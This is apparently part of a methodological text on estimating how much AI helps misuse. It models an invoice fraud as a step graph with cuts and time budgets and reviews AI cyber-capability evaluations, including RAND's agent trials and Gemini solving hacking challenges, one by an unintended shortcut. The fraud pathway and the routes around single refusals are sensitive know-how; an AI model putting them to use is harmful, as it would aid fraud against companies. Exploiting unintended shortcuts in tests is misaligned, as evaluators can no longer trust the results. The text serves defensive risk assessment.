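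AI can change how the steps combine as well as how well each one is done. The clerk has ten weeks of evenings and may have time to write or phone, but not both. An AI agent that did both for him could turn the CHOICE into an OR, provided a failed first approach didn't alert the company. His chance of success would then rise even if neither the emails nor the calls became more convincing. An assessor who tested only the quality of the emails and calls would miss this increase.

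For the clerk working with an ordinary chatbot, the layout looks like this. The four steps join with AND.

| Step | It succeeds when | It fails when | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research a target | He has chosen a company and a supplier to impersonate | He gives up, which lowers the number of attempts | None |
| Make a credible approach | A request reaches the right person and looks genuine | It never arrives, or looks false at first sight | Writing or voice (CHOICE) |
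| Get a payment approved | The company sends the money | Someone checks with the real supplier, or refuses | None |
| Move the money | It is out of reach when the company complains | The bank freezes or returns it | None |

Writing down how each step fails takes a little longer than listing the steps, but it is the easiest way to notice when two steps fail for the same reason.

### A bad division of the same fraud

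Suppose an assessor divides the middle of the fraud differently and arrives at these invented chances of success:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Write an invoice with no mistakes | 60% | 90% |
| Make a credible approach | 50% | 75% |
| Avoid making the recipient suspicious | 50% | 50% |
| Get the payment approved | 4% | 4% |
| **All four** | **0.6%** | **1.35%** |

The first line isn't a necessary step, because companies sometimes pay invoices that contain mistakes, and any benefit from good writing is already part of making a credible approach. The third line counts failures that the fourth already includes. The 4 percent is the share of believable invoices that companies pay, and suspicious recipients are one reason they don't pay the rest.

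With those two lines removed, the chance of getting paid is 2 percent without AI and 3 percent with it, which is 1.5 times as high. The bad division makes successful fraud look much rarer than it is. It also exaggerates what AI adds, because it puts the chance with AI at 2.25 times the chance without it.

The first error is fairly easy to spot if there are records of comparable frauds from before criminals used AI. If about 2 percent of those attempts succeeded, a model that gives 0.6 percent has something wrong with it. Multiplying everything by a correction factor until the total matches the records would fix the baseline but leave the effect of AI just as exaggerated, since both columns would grow in proportion.

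Where there are no records, the assessor can exclude a line from the list of steps if the fraud could still succeed when that step failed, or if the failure would already count as a failure of another step. "Write an invoice with no mistakes" should not be a step because the fraud could succeed despite a mistake. "Avoid making the recipient suspicious" should not be one because that failure would already be counted under another step.

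### How finely to divide

Smaller steps give each expert less to think about at once and show where AI makes a difference. If uplift in the invoice fraud comes almost entirely from better phone calls, companies know what to guard against. Small steps are also easier to match with tests, because a benchmark usually measures a narrow skill.

Splitting a step into parts only helps if somebody has built the right tests. Murray and colleagues based their first estimates on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which consist of hacking puzzles and real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests persuasion, though several of the scenarios depend on it. Treating the phone call and the email as separate steps would at least make the missing test obvious.

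The main objection to fine division is that nobody can list every route. Someone who has investigated hundreds of invoice frauds can estimate how often such frauds succeed without being able to describe every method. If the assessor asks only about emails and phone calls, the answer leaves out false invoices that arrive by post. ATT&CK has the same limitation because MITRE builds it largely from public reports, and Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of incidents discovered never become public. Attackers can also use new techniques before ATT&CK lists them. MITRE added a campaign involving an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, along with new AI-enabled techniques, only in October 2026.

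Experts can also picture different attacks while answering the same questions. One may imagine a fraudster who exchanges friendly emails with the accounts department for a month, and give him a high chance of being believed. Another may imagine a single urgent call on a Friday afternoon, and give the fraudster a high chance of moving the money before anyone notices. An assessor who combines the first expert's figure for the approach with the second's for the money is describing an attack that neither expert imagined. Averaging their answers to each question reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Asking for a single estimate of the whole fraud avoids it, because both experts then judge the same outcome, even if they imagine different ways of reaching it.

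The experts' workload also limits how many steps the pathway can be divided into. Murray and colleagues asked their panel to estimate ten quantities in a ransomware model at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates, with reasons, and then revisit them in a second round. One more step would add five sets per expert per round.

Detail in one part of the pathway can't make up for a rough guess in another. In one of the cyber scenarios, criminals steal passwords and sell them. Murray and colleagues modelled the theft in some depth. They estimated the damage done later, when the buyers use the passwords, much more roughly, though it may be most of the total. For the invoice fraud, ten carefully defined steps leading up to the payment would be of limited use if the chance of recovering the money were a guess.

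Researchers disagree about whether dividing a question makes the final answer more accurate, so it is sensible to ask experts to estimate the whole step as well as its parts. If the two estimates differ widely, the experts may have thought of a route that the assessor left out, or the assessor may have counted something twice.

### What assessors can publish

Murray and colleagues publish their numbers so that other specialists can see exactly where they disagree. They include one complete model as an example, the ransomware attack on a small company. This probably reveals little that is new to attackers, because MITRE already describes the techniques publicly. With biological weapons, even knowing which route specialists consider most promising could help an attacker.

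In such cases an assessor can publish the names of the stages, what counts as success at each one, how the stages connect, and a range for each estimate. The assessor keeps private the techniques within each stage, the prompts that testers used, and the detailed test results. MITRE makes a similar compromise with its evidence. Strom and colleagues explain that MITRE can add a technique to ATT&CK based on non-public reports of its use, as long as public sources already show that the technique exists.

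Outside reviewers can use an outline like this to check the arithmetic, try other numbers and object that a stage is missing. But they can't tell from it whether the techniques within a stage are the right ones, whether the experts had the same attack in mind, or whether a test resembled the task it stood for. The outline also hides mistakes inside a stage. If the assessor in the bad example had published a single stage called "persuade the company to pay", readers would have seen success rise from 0.6 to 1.35 percent but couldn't have known that the assessor had counted good writing twice.

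Private data cause a similar problem, because outsiders can't repeat an analysis of data they can't see. Public data on cyberattacks are poor, though, because attackers mostly talk about their successes and victims often stay silent. Rodriguez and colleagues had access to incident data from Google and its security firm Mandiant, which Murray and colleagues regard as a better basis for future models.

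The assessor can let a few independent specialists read the full version in confidence and publish their conclusions, including any objections the assessor rejected. It helps if they also state which parts they saw, since someone who checked only the probabilities can't vouch for how the assessor divided the pathway into steps.

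## Step graphs and what an actor can reach with and without AI

Once an assessor has listed the steps and decided how they combine, it is useful to ask which steps a given actor could complete, and which of those the actor could complete only with the AI system. The assessor can do this before estimating any probabilities, using a *step graph*, a diagram of the steps and what each one depends on.

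### What the graph contains

Each step has one or more sets of *prerequisites*. The actor has to complete every step in at least one of the sets before starting the new step. Each step also has a required level of skill, *d*, which is the least an actor needs when using the tools in the comparison condition. The actor's own level at that step is *s*, and *a* is the amount by which the AI system lowers the requirement. A step is *reachable* if the actor can reach all the steps in one of its prerequisite sets, and if

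s ≥ d − a

Without the AI system, *a* is zero.

The table gives invented levels for the invoice fraud, on a scale from 0 (no relevant skill) to 5 (a leading specialist).

| Step | Prerequisites | Required level (d) | Lowered by AI (a) | Level needed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research a target | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Written approach | Research | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Voice approach | Research | 4 | 3 | 1 |
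| Get the payment approved | Written or voice approach | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Move the money | Approval | 3 | 0 | 3 |

These numbers depend on the comparison condition. If a fraudster who lost access to the new model could use an open-weight one instead, *d* should be the level he needs with the open-weight model, and *a* should include only what the new model adds beyond the open-weight model.

### Marking the reachable steps

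The assessor works out what the actor can reach as follows:

1. Set *a* to zero for every step.
2. Mark every step that has no prerequisites and that the actor is skilled enough to complete.
3. Go through the unmarked steps, and mark any whose prerequisites now have marks and that the actor is skilled enough to complete.
4. Repeat until a full pass adds no new marks.
5. Clear the marks, put in the AI system's values of *a*, and do it all again.
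6. Compare the two sets of marked steps.

The marking has to end, because every pass except the last adds at least one mark and the number of steps is limited.

The assessor can check the steps in any order and get the same result, as long as completing one step never undoes another. Suppose two assessors mark the same graph in different orders, and the first marks some steps that the second doesn't. When the first assessor made the earliest of these extra marks, the second assessor's final graph already included every step the first had marked until then, so the step's prerequisites are complete in both graphs. The actor's skill is also the same, so the second assessor could have marked the step too, which means they stopped too early. The same argument works with the assessors swapped, so if both finish, they get the same answer.

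By similar reasoning, if *a* is never negative, AI help can add steps to the reachable set but never remove any. In practice *a* may be negative, because a novice who trusts a confident wrong answer from a chatbot may do worse than one who has no chatbot.

### Three fraudsters

Actor A has level 2 at every step. Without AI, he can research a company, but he isn't good enough at writing or phone calls to make a credible approach, so he completes only one stage. With AI, he needs only level 1 for either kind of approach, and he can also get the payment approved, so he completes three stages. But moving the money takes level 3 even with AI, so the bank recovers the payment and he ends up with no money.

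Actor B is the same except that he has level 3 at moving money, perhaps because he once worked in a bank. Without AI, he never gets a payment to move, so this skill doesn't help him, but with AI he completes the fraud.

Actor C has level 4 at every step and can complete the fraud with or without AI.

AI can therefore change the outcome for actors when the only steps they can't complete on their own are ones it helps with. It lowers the requirement for three of the five steps for every actor who uses it, but it changes the outcome only for B.

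Actors with the same skill level at every step gain nothing from AI in this example. *ATM* (2023) presents a formal language for asking questions about attack trees. One of its questions is what minimum skill an attacker would need to cut off a small satellite's communications, given an assumed skill requirement for one part of the attack. A similar question about the fraud is what minimum skill level would be enough if it were the same at every step. The answer is 3 with or without AI, because moving the money requires 3 either way. An assessor who describes each actor by a single number would therefore conclude that AI makes no difference to this fraud, and would overlook B.

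The result also depends on where the pathway ends. If the fraud counts as complete when the company pays, A succeeds with AI and fails without it. The former clerk in the scope statement has no criminal contacts and probably resembles A more than B, so the choice of endpoint could decide whether the assessment finds any uplift for him.

### The ladder picture

In CSIS's ladder picture, AI supplies some of the rungs an actor lacks, and the ladder leads to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The gate's height represents how difficult it is to reach, not how bad the harm would be.

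A malicious plan can require materials, staff, authority or a distribution network as well as skill. CSIS gives the example of propaganda, which AI can write but which achieves little without an audience that trusts the source. Someone filling in a table of skill levels can easily forget these requirements. In a step graph, each would be a prerequisite that AI does not supply.

The ladder is less helpful for judging how close an actor is to completing the plan. AI gives A two more rungs and leaves only one missing, so he looks close, but he may never find a way to move the money. A single ladder also can't show alternative routes. B can approach the company in writing or by phone, and losing one of these options doesn't stop him.

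### Attack graphs in network security

Step graphs are adapted from attack graphs, which map the ways an intruder could move through a computer network. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed building attack graphs from a library of known attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker. The profile covers skill, money, software tools and physical access, so an analyst can tell which attacks only skilled and well-funded attackers could carry out. The profile can also change during the attack, as when an intruder installs a program that listens to network traffic and can then use it in later steps.

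In 2002, security testers usually drew attack graphs by hand. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002) generated them with software in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*. Each point in their graph stands for a possible state of the whole network, including everything the intruder has gained so far, and such graphs grow very quickly. According to the text of the paper in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004), the software took about five seconds to analyse two machines behind a firewall and four types of attack. With two more machines, four more types of attack and some other additions, it took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 points and 68,364 connections.

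Later the same year, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik showed in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002) that the larger problem needed at most 229 points. Each point stands for a single fact, such as whether the intruder can log in to a certain machine. Their software marks facts as they become true, much as an assessor marks steps. They need so few points because they assume *monotonicity*, which means that nothing an intruder does takes away his ability to do something else. He never has to go back, so the software doesn't need to consider every order in which he might act.

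Some attacks break this assumption, at least in theory. One attack uses up a port on a machine that the intruder may need for another attack. Ammann and colleagues reply that he can switch the port back and forth between them. Another attack repairs the weakness it has just exploited, but that only keeps other intruders out. In over a year of encoding attacks from training sessions for security testers, their laboratory had found none that fitted the assumption worse than these.

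They did leave out what happens when an intruder gets caught, which also matters for fraud. A clumsy phone call can alert a company and cause the email that follows to fail. The marking procedure doesn't allow for this because, in it, actors attempt only the steps they have the skill for and always succeed at them. For the same reason, it gives the same results for OR and CHOICE, provided the actor knows in advance which approach he is capable of.

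In *SPEAR*, Podder, Caglar and colleagues (2025) dropped the monotonicity assumption, so that an attack could make facts false as well as true. They proved that deciding whether any successful attack exists is then PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. Speed is much less of a problem in a misuse assessment, because a pathway with 12 steps has only 4,096 possible combinations of completed steps, and a computer can check them all. Monotonicity is useful here mainly because it lets people check the result by hand.

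Some recent work on attack graphs and AI treats the AI system as the target. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) maps attacks on applications built from several AI agents, and *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses attack trees with added defences to examine a healthcare system that relies on a language model.

The most similar models for misuse are the nine cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues, in which the attacker has to succeed at every step included, but they estimate probabilities instead of using skill thresholds. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines an AI model of proteins and judges that it could make four of the seven steps in a standard chain of biological misuse easier. As the example of the three fraudsters shows, a count like this can't establish whether AI changes the outcome for anyone, because that depends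 on who can complete the remaining steps. The paper also notes that new technology may let an actor bypass a step. An assessor would have to add an extra route to the graph with AI to show this, because lowering *d* would not be enough.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the steps an actor can reach with and without AI in a case of misuse, and specialists may not agree on what format it should take. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

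### Cuts

A *cut* is a set of steps that, if all are blocked, closes every route to the goal. The invoice fraud has two routes, one using a written approach and the other a phone call. Both require research, approval and moving the money, so each of those steps is a cut by itself. The written approach and the phone call are a cut only together, since blocking just one leaves the other route open.

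Withdrawing AI help from a step doesn't necessarily block it. If the system refuses to help B with research, he does it himself, because he has level 2 and needs only level 1. If it refuses to help with either his emails or his phone calls, he uses the other, and he is stuck only if it refuses both. A developer who tests these two safeguards one at a time will find that neither stops B, and may wrongly conclude that they aren't worth having.

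Murray and colleagues suggest looking for a single AI capability that makes a whole pathway possible and aiming safeguards at it. If B's emails and calls both depend on the system imitating a real supplier, one safeguard against impersonation might cover both.

The developer can't block approval or moving the money, because B does those steps without AI, but companies and banks can make them harder. A rule that staff must phone the real supplier before paying a new account might raise the level needed for approval from 2 to 3. That would stop B whether or not he had AI, though it wouldn't stop C.

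Finding the smallest cut in a large graph is hard. Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, show that the task is equivalent to the *minimum hitting set* problem, which is to choose the fewest items that include at least one from every list in a collection. Here each list would contain the steps on one route. They also give an approximate method with a proven limit on how far its answer can be from the best one. The smallest cut may not be the most practical, however, since two safeguards can cost less than one.

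### Where the method can mislead

With a hard threshold, B always moves the money and A never does, though in reality B would sometimes fail and A might occasionally succeed. A system that raised C's chance of success from 50 to 90 percent would also appear to add nothing, because C already counts as able to reach every step.

Hard thresholds can hide large changes in an attacker's chance of success. In an example in Longstaff and Wing, Sheyner and colleagues assigned arbitrary chances of detection to each type of attack on their small network and calculated that an intruder had a 20 percent chance of taking over the database machine unnoticed. A second detector, between the two machines, cut this to 2.5 percent. A graph with hard thresholds would not show the change, since the intruder could still get through unnoticed. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) avoids this problem in its case study by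 drawing success or failure at random each time a simulated attacker tries a step, with harder steps expected to take more attempts.

Estimates close to the threshold need the most care. B has exactly the level he needs for approval and for moving the money, so he would fail if either requirement were one level higher. With AI, he has a level to spare on both kinds of approach, so he would still succeed if the system lowered each of those requirements by one level less than the table assumes. The finding that AI lets B succeed is therefore more sensitive to errors about the two steps where AI doesn't help than to errors about how much AI helps. Repeating the marking with each requirement one level higher and one level lower takes a few minutes and shows which estimates affect the result.

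Using a single scale is another weakness. Level 3 at writing and level 3 at moving money have little in common, and even one step can need several skills. A fraudster on the phone needs fluent English, some knowledge of invoices and the ability to stay calm when someone asks an unexpected question. A chatbot can provide a script but may not help him stay calm. The assessor can give each skill its own requirement and count the step as reachable only if the actor meets them all. Gandhi and colleagues mention that some attack graphs already treat an attacker's capabilities as preconditions.

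Subtracting *a* from *d* also assumes that AI acts as an adviser. With AI advice, a voice approach still requires level 1, so someone at level 0 can't make one. If an AI agent makes the calls itself, it is better to estimate the agent's own level and count the step as reachable when either the agent or the advised actor is good enough.

Missing routes are harder to deal with. Jackson and colleagues observe that classical risk methods assume people can identify in advance most of the ways things can go wrong, which is a poor fit for general-purpose AI. If the assessor overlooks a route, the graph may show that an actor can't reach the goal when he can. Overlooking a prerequisite makes the actor look more capable than he is.

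Leaving a route out of the graph can also exaggerate the effect of AI. Suppose B could send a false invoice by post, which required only level 2. He could then complete the fraud without AI, so his success would no longer depend on the system. Blocking both the written and voice approaches would also no longer be a cut if the assessor had defined the written approach as email only.

Hired help also changes the graph. If A pays someone to move the money, he is in the same position as B, and his success depends on whether he has AI. If he can also hire someone to write and make calls, he doesn't need AI. The assessor can include a helper as an alternative way of completing a step, with finding and paying that person as prerequisites. AI might make those prerequisites easier too.

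Such arrangements are common in crime. One of the scenarios Murray and colleagues modelled involves buying stolen passwords, which takes money and contacts more than skill. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) found that romance scams rely on large numbers of workers, many of them coerced, who mostly do scripted text work. An organisation like that can already reach the steps where a language model helps. The model would mainly save it labour, which a comparison of reachable steps doesn't measure.

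### Budgets and cheapest routes

Labeling each step in the graph with the time it takes shows some of these savings. Suppose C has only 30 hours for the fraud, and the steps take him the following invented amounts of time.

| Step | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research a target | 10 | 4 |
| Written approach | 12 | 3 |
| Voice approach | 8 | 6 |
| Get the payment approved | 6 | 6 |
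| Move the money | 15 | 15 |

C has the skill for every step, but his time is limited. Without AI, his quickest route is by phone and takes 39 hours, so he can't finish in time. With AI, he can finish in time by the written route, which takes 28 hours.

C's time limit also changes which cuts are needed. If the system stops helping him with written approaches but still helps with everything else, the written route takes 37 hours and the phone route takes 31. Both exceed his limit, so withdrawing help with written approaches is enough to stop him. Stopping B required withdrawing help with both written and phone approaches.

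A budget breaks the monotonicity assumption, because time spent on one step is no longer available for another. The assessor therefore has to add up the time each route takes as well as mark the individual steps. That is simple for the fraud but can be difficult in a large graph. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, study the related problem of how much damage an attacker can do within a given budget. They prove that this problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case, but they give a faster method for diagrams in which no two branches share a step.

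Phillips and Swiler recommend looking at every route that is nearly as short as the shortest, because the lengths are only estimates. C's phone route with AI takes 31 hours. If the assessor has overestimated it by an hour, withdrawing help from written approaches won't stop him after all. A defender can also try to lengthen the shortest route, which is one aim of Podder and colleagues' method. If new checks by the bank added three hours to moving the money, C would need at least 31 hours even with AI helping at every step it can.

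## Finding costly steps and scoring how much AI cheapens them

C, the most skilled of the three fraudsters, could complete every step without AI, so the system only saved him time. To measure savings like his, an assessor estimates how long each step takes without AI, identifies the steps that take up most of the total time, and estimates how much AI shortens them.

A step's cost is the hours of work, money and knowledge it requires, plus whatever makes it hard to repeat. C needs 8 hours for each voice approach, so an AI agent that made the calls for him would save up to 8 hours on one company and up to 400 on fifty. If he researches the building trade only once, AI help with that research saves him the same few hours however many builders he contacts.

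### Why the size of a step matters

Suppose a plan takes 100 hours, and AI cuts the time for one of its steps by 90 percent. The effect depends on which step it is:

| Step | Hours without AI | If AI cuts step 1 | If AI cuts step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 | 60 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **46** | **95.5** |

The overall saving is the step's share of the total multiplied by the size of the cut. This is 54 percent for step 1 (60 percent × 90 percent) but only 4.5 percent for step 4. Even an AI system that did step 1 instantly would leave 40 hours of work.

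Once AI has shortened step 1, step 2 becomes the bottleneck, taking 22 of the remaining 46 hours. If a later model cuts step 2 by 90 percent, it saves 19.8 hours, which is 43 percent of the shortened plan but would have been only a fifth of the original. The same ability can therefore add much more once an earlier model has removed a different bottleneck, so assessors have to repeat the analysis as models improve.

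Shorter plans also allow more attempts. Someone with 1,000 hours a year could carry out the original plan 10 times or the 46-hour version 21 times.

### Google DeepMind's four stages

Rodriguez and colleagues built their cyberattack framework around this kind of saving. They argue that the main danger from advanced AI in this field is that it could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap, such as finding a previously unknown software flaw, which can take an expert months. They compare their method to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the prices of a basket of goods.

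The researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with records of past incidents. They chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware, denial of service and the use of previously unknown flaws. They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. Some of the evidence came from Google's monitoring of its own Gemini models, and that part covers only Gemini users whom Google identified as hackers.

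A fixed basket of attacks may understate how much AI saves attackers, because they can switch to the attacks that AI makes easier. Inflation measures that use a fixed basket have the same weakness, since they miss part of what shoppers save by switching to a product that has become cheaper. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and plan to keep updating the basket.

**Bottleneck analysis.** Besides studying incident data, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would take a Google security specialist of average skill, working without AI, to repeat thirteen major attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry. For each stage of the Cyber Kill Chain, the experts gave ranges for the days of work and the money spent, and said how confident they were. They then reviewed each other's estimates. The researchers converted the days into dollars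 at a salary of $500,000 a year, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the attack's total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
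| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

The shares add up to about 100 percent and several are below 10, so they are probably averages over all thirteen attacks, including those where the stage was not a bottleneck. One espionage operation, SolarWinds, accounts for most of the last figure in the table, the $525,000 average cost of actions on objectives. Without it, the average is $16,500.

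The salary affects which stages count as bottlenecks. Suppose an attack takes ten days' work and $2,000 of equipment. At $500,000 a year, a working day costs about $2,000, so the equipment is 9 percent of the total and falls just short of being a bottleneck. For a criminal whose time is worth $100 a day, the equipment is two-thirds of the total.

The 10 percent rule also depends on how finely the assessor divides the pathway. In C's 39-hour phone route, the shortest step takes 6 hours, or 15 percent, so all four steps are bottlenecks. If the assessor split the 15 hours for moving the money into five equal steps, each would take under 8 percent and none of them would be a bottleneck, though the work would be the same. Ranking the steps by how long they take and asking what AI could save on each is more informative than a cutoff.

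The survey resembles an earlier method from *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* (Haga, 2020), which estimates the resources an attacker needs at each stage. That method was most accurate for specific attacks and less useful when an attacker had many possible routes. It suits the thirteen historical attacks well because their routes are known, but someone assessing future misuse often doesn't know which route an attacker would take.

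To test how much easier AI makes each bottleneck to overcome, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measuring how long the AI takes compared with a person or ordinary software, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. In practice, they gave the model 50 unpublished hacking challenges from the company Pattern Labs and reported how many it solved. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into a system or getting past its defences.

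The last stage is meant to produce a combined "cost differential score", which is higher the more a model could lower attackers' costs. Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates and a chart of potential savings by stage, but no combined score.

The combined figure is hard to produce because a model's success rate doesn't show how much work it saves. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 30 percent of the challenges in malware development, which roughly corresponds to weaponization. If that made weaponization 30 percent cheaper, the average attack would become about 11 percent cheaper. But the model might have solved only the quick challenges, which would save an expert very little, or done most of the work on challenges it failed, which would save an expert a lot. Turning a success rate into a saving requires knowing how long a person would take on each challenge, both alone and when finishing what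 the AI started.

### From 11 of 50 to nearly all the hard ones

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in commands or kept trying variations of a failed idea. It did best at operational security (staying hidden), solving 40 percent of those challenges, and worst at exploiting software flaws, solving about 6 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that staying hidden may depend less on long sequences of perfectly written commands. They also observed that tests of AI had focused on exploiting flaws and neglected evasion, where the model did better.

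Most of these challenges soon became too easy for later models. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November 2025. On two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved them without it.

Part of the increase may come from more generous testing. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 30 interactions per challenge, each limited to one command. For the later tests, Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge, let the model search the web, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a sensible way to test what a model can do, but it is less useful for measuring cost, because a model that succeeds once in 200 tries costs far more to use than one that succeeds every time.

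Google had also developed 13 harder challenges that require the model to carry out a multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google took this as confirmation that the model had not reached its threshold for cyber uplift, which is enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The result is weaker evidence about how much work the model saves an attacker. If a model completed three of four stages and a person did the last, the attempt would count as a failure, even though the model might have saved the person most of the work.

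By October 2026 Google was less confident. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company could not rule out that the model, without its safeguards, was approaching the same threshold. Later that month Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which specialises in software and security. Without safeguards, it scored 88.2 percent on SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding flaws in real software, and 54.8 percent on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can tell if flaws are exploitable, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). These tests differ from the 50 challenges, so the scores can't extend the same trend line, but the tests cover skills at which Gemini 2.0 Flash was weakest.

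### Graph of Effort

In *Graph of Effort*, Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025) ask how much effort it takes an attacker to use AI, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues ask how much effort AI saves the attacker. Mehra and colleagues' method is for security analysts who have found a software flaw and want to know how exposed it is to attacks that use AI.

The analyst takes the first four stages of the Cyber Kill Chain, from reconnaissance to exploitation, and asks up to three yes-or-no questions about each:

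1. Is there a ready-made AI tool or model for this stage? If so, the score is 0.
2. If not, is there a dataset or training setup for building one? If so, the score is 1.
3. If not, is there a tool that can generate the training data automatically? If so, the score is 2, and otherwise it is 3.

The analyst can skip stages that don't apply, and the flaw's overall score is the lowest score among the rest. For a flaw in the login page of service-desk software, for example, finding victims scores 2 because the attacker would have to build a model for it. Preparing and delivering the attack both score 0 because language models can already help with them, so the overall score is 0, the greatest exposure to AI. A network switch flaw that requires local access to exploit scores 3.

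The method is quick, and yes-or-no questions leave less room for personal judgement than ratings such as "low" or "medium". But a score of 0 doesn't mean that AI helps much. In the service-desk example, using AI to prepare the attack takes no effort, but it also saves hardly any. Mehra and colleagues acknowledge that simple text substitution would work instead.

Taking the lowest score also lets one easy stage decide the result. A chatbot can write a false invoice, so the whole invoice fraud would score 0 even if AI were no help with getting the invoice paid or moving the money. That may suit a defender who wants a cautious first ranking, but not an assessor trying to measure uplift. Mehra and colleagues also assume an attacker with unlimited resources and skill in AI, so the method can't distinguish the former clerk from a state agency. With today's general-purpose models, the answer to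 the first question is yes for so many tasks that most flaws would probably tie at 0.

### Cost or probability

The time and money a step takes are often easier to observe than its chance of success, especially when an AI agent does the work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an earlier trial in which people struggled with a set of hacking challenges even with AI help, and the uplift was not statistically significant. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with simple instructions and minimal supervision. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. An assessor can take such figures directly from the run time and the bill. They also capture gains in speed, which a test of the success rate alone would miss.

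A bill measures cost only at current prices. Google plans to double the price of Gemini 4 Carbon after an introductory period, which would double the AI bill for a step without making the model less capable.

Combining time, money and skill into one measure is harder. Ten days of an expert's time are not equivalent to a hundred days of a beginner's, because the beginner may never manage the step. Money also can't always buy time or skill. The clerk has $2,000 but no criminal contacts, so he may not be able to hire someone to move the money even if he can afford the fee. It is safer to report hours, money and required skill separately, and convert them only when the actor could exchange one for another.

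A step that takes little time can still be the one where most attempts fail. Getting the payment approved takes C only 6 hours, but if companies pay 4 percent of believable invoices, 96 percent of the attempts that reach this step fail. An assessor who looked only at hours would focus more on moving the money, which takes 15 hours.

One way to combine the two measures is to divide the hours an attempt takes by its chance of success. If an attempt takes 100 hours and succeeds 2 percent of the time, each success takes 5,000 hours on average. Cutting the attempt to 46 hours lowers that to 2,300, while doubling the chance of success lowers it to 2,500. The two improvements are worth about the same to a fraudster who can keep trying, but the higher chance of success matters much more to an insider who will lose his access after one failure. The calculation is also accurate only if failed attempts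 take as long as successful ones, which is unlikely if most of them fail early.

### Why scores from 1 to 5 don't add up

When assessors can't estimate the hours or dollars a step takes, they may give it a score instead. A scale from 1 to 5 is usually *ordinal*, which means a higher score indicates more, but the gaps between scores need not be equal. Adding the scores treats those gaps as equal, which can rank two AI systems in the wrong order.

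Suppose 1 means that AI saves less than an hour on a step, 2 means 1 to 5 hours, 3 means 5 to 20, 4 means 20 to 50, and 5 means more than 50. Two systems help with the same three steps:

| | Hours saved on each step | Scores | Sum of scores | Total hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 54, 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 1, 1 | 7 | 55 |
| System Y | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 18 |

Y has the higher sum, although X saves three times as many hours. Multiplying the scores makes the error worse, since X gets 5 and Y gets 27.

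The result also depends on arbitrary labels. If the assessor called the top category 30 instead of 5, the categories would keep their order and meaning, but X would now score higher whether the assessor added the scores (32 to 9) or multiplied them (30 to 27). Averages have the same problem, including the weighted average that Mehra and colleagues allow as an alternative to the lowest score. Using the lowest score avoids this problem, because relabelling the categories without changing their order doesn't change which stage scores lowest.

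An assessor who has only scores can compare two models on the same step, or count the steps on which each reaches a given level. To get a total, it is better to use the hours that the categories represent. X's scores mean it saves more than 50 hours, and Y's mean it saves between 15 and 60. Those ranges overlap, so the assessor can't tell from the scores alone which system saves more, and needs a better estimate of the hours.

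## Putting probabilities on steps and combining them

Probabilities of success are easier to combine than scores from 1 to 5 because an assessor can multiply them to get the share of attempts that succeed. The hard part is defining each probability correctly and allowing for steps that tend to succeed or fail together.

### The risk equation

Murray and colleagues calculate risk as *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*, where *N* is the number of actors, *A* is the number of attempts per actor per year, *P* is the chance of success and *D* is the average harm from a success. *P* covers all the steps of the pathway.

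Earlier, giving up during the research meant fewer attempts, which lowers *A*. In the example below, an attempt begins with the research, so giving up lowers *P* instead. Lowering both would count the same failure twice.

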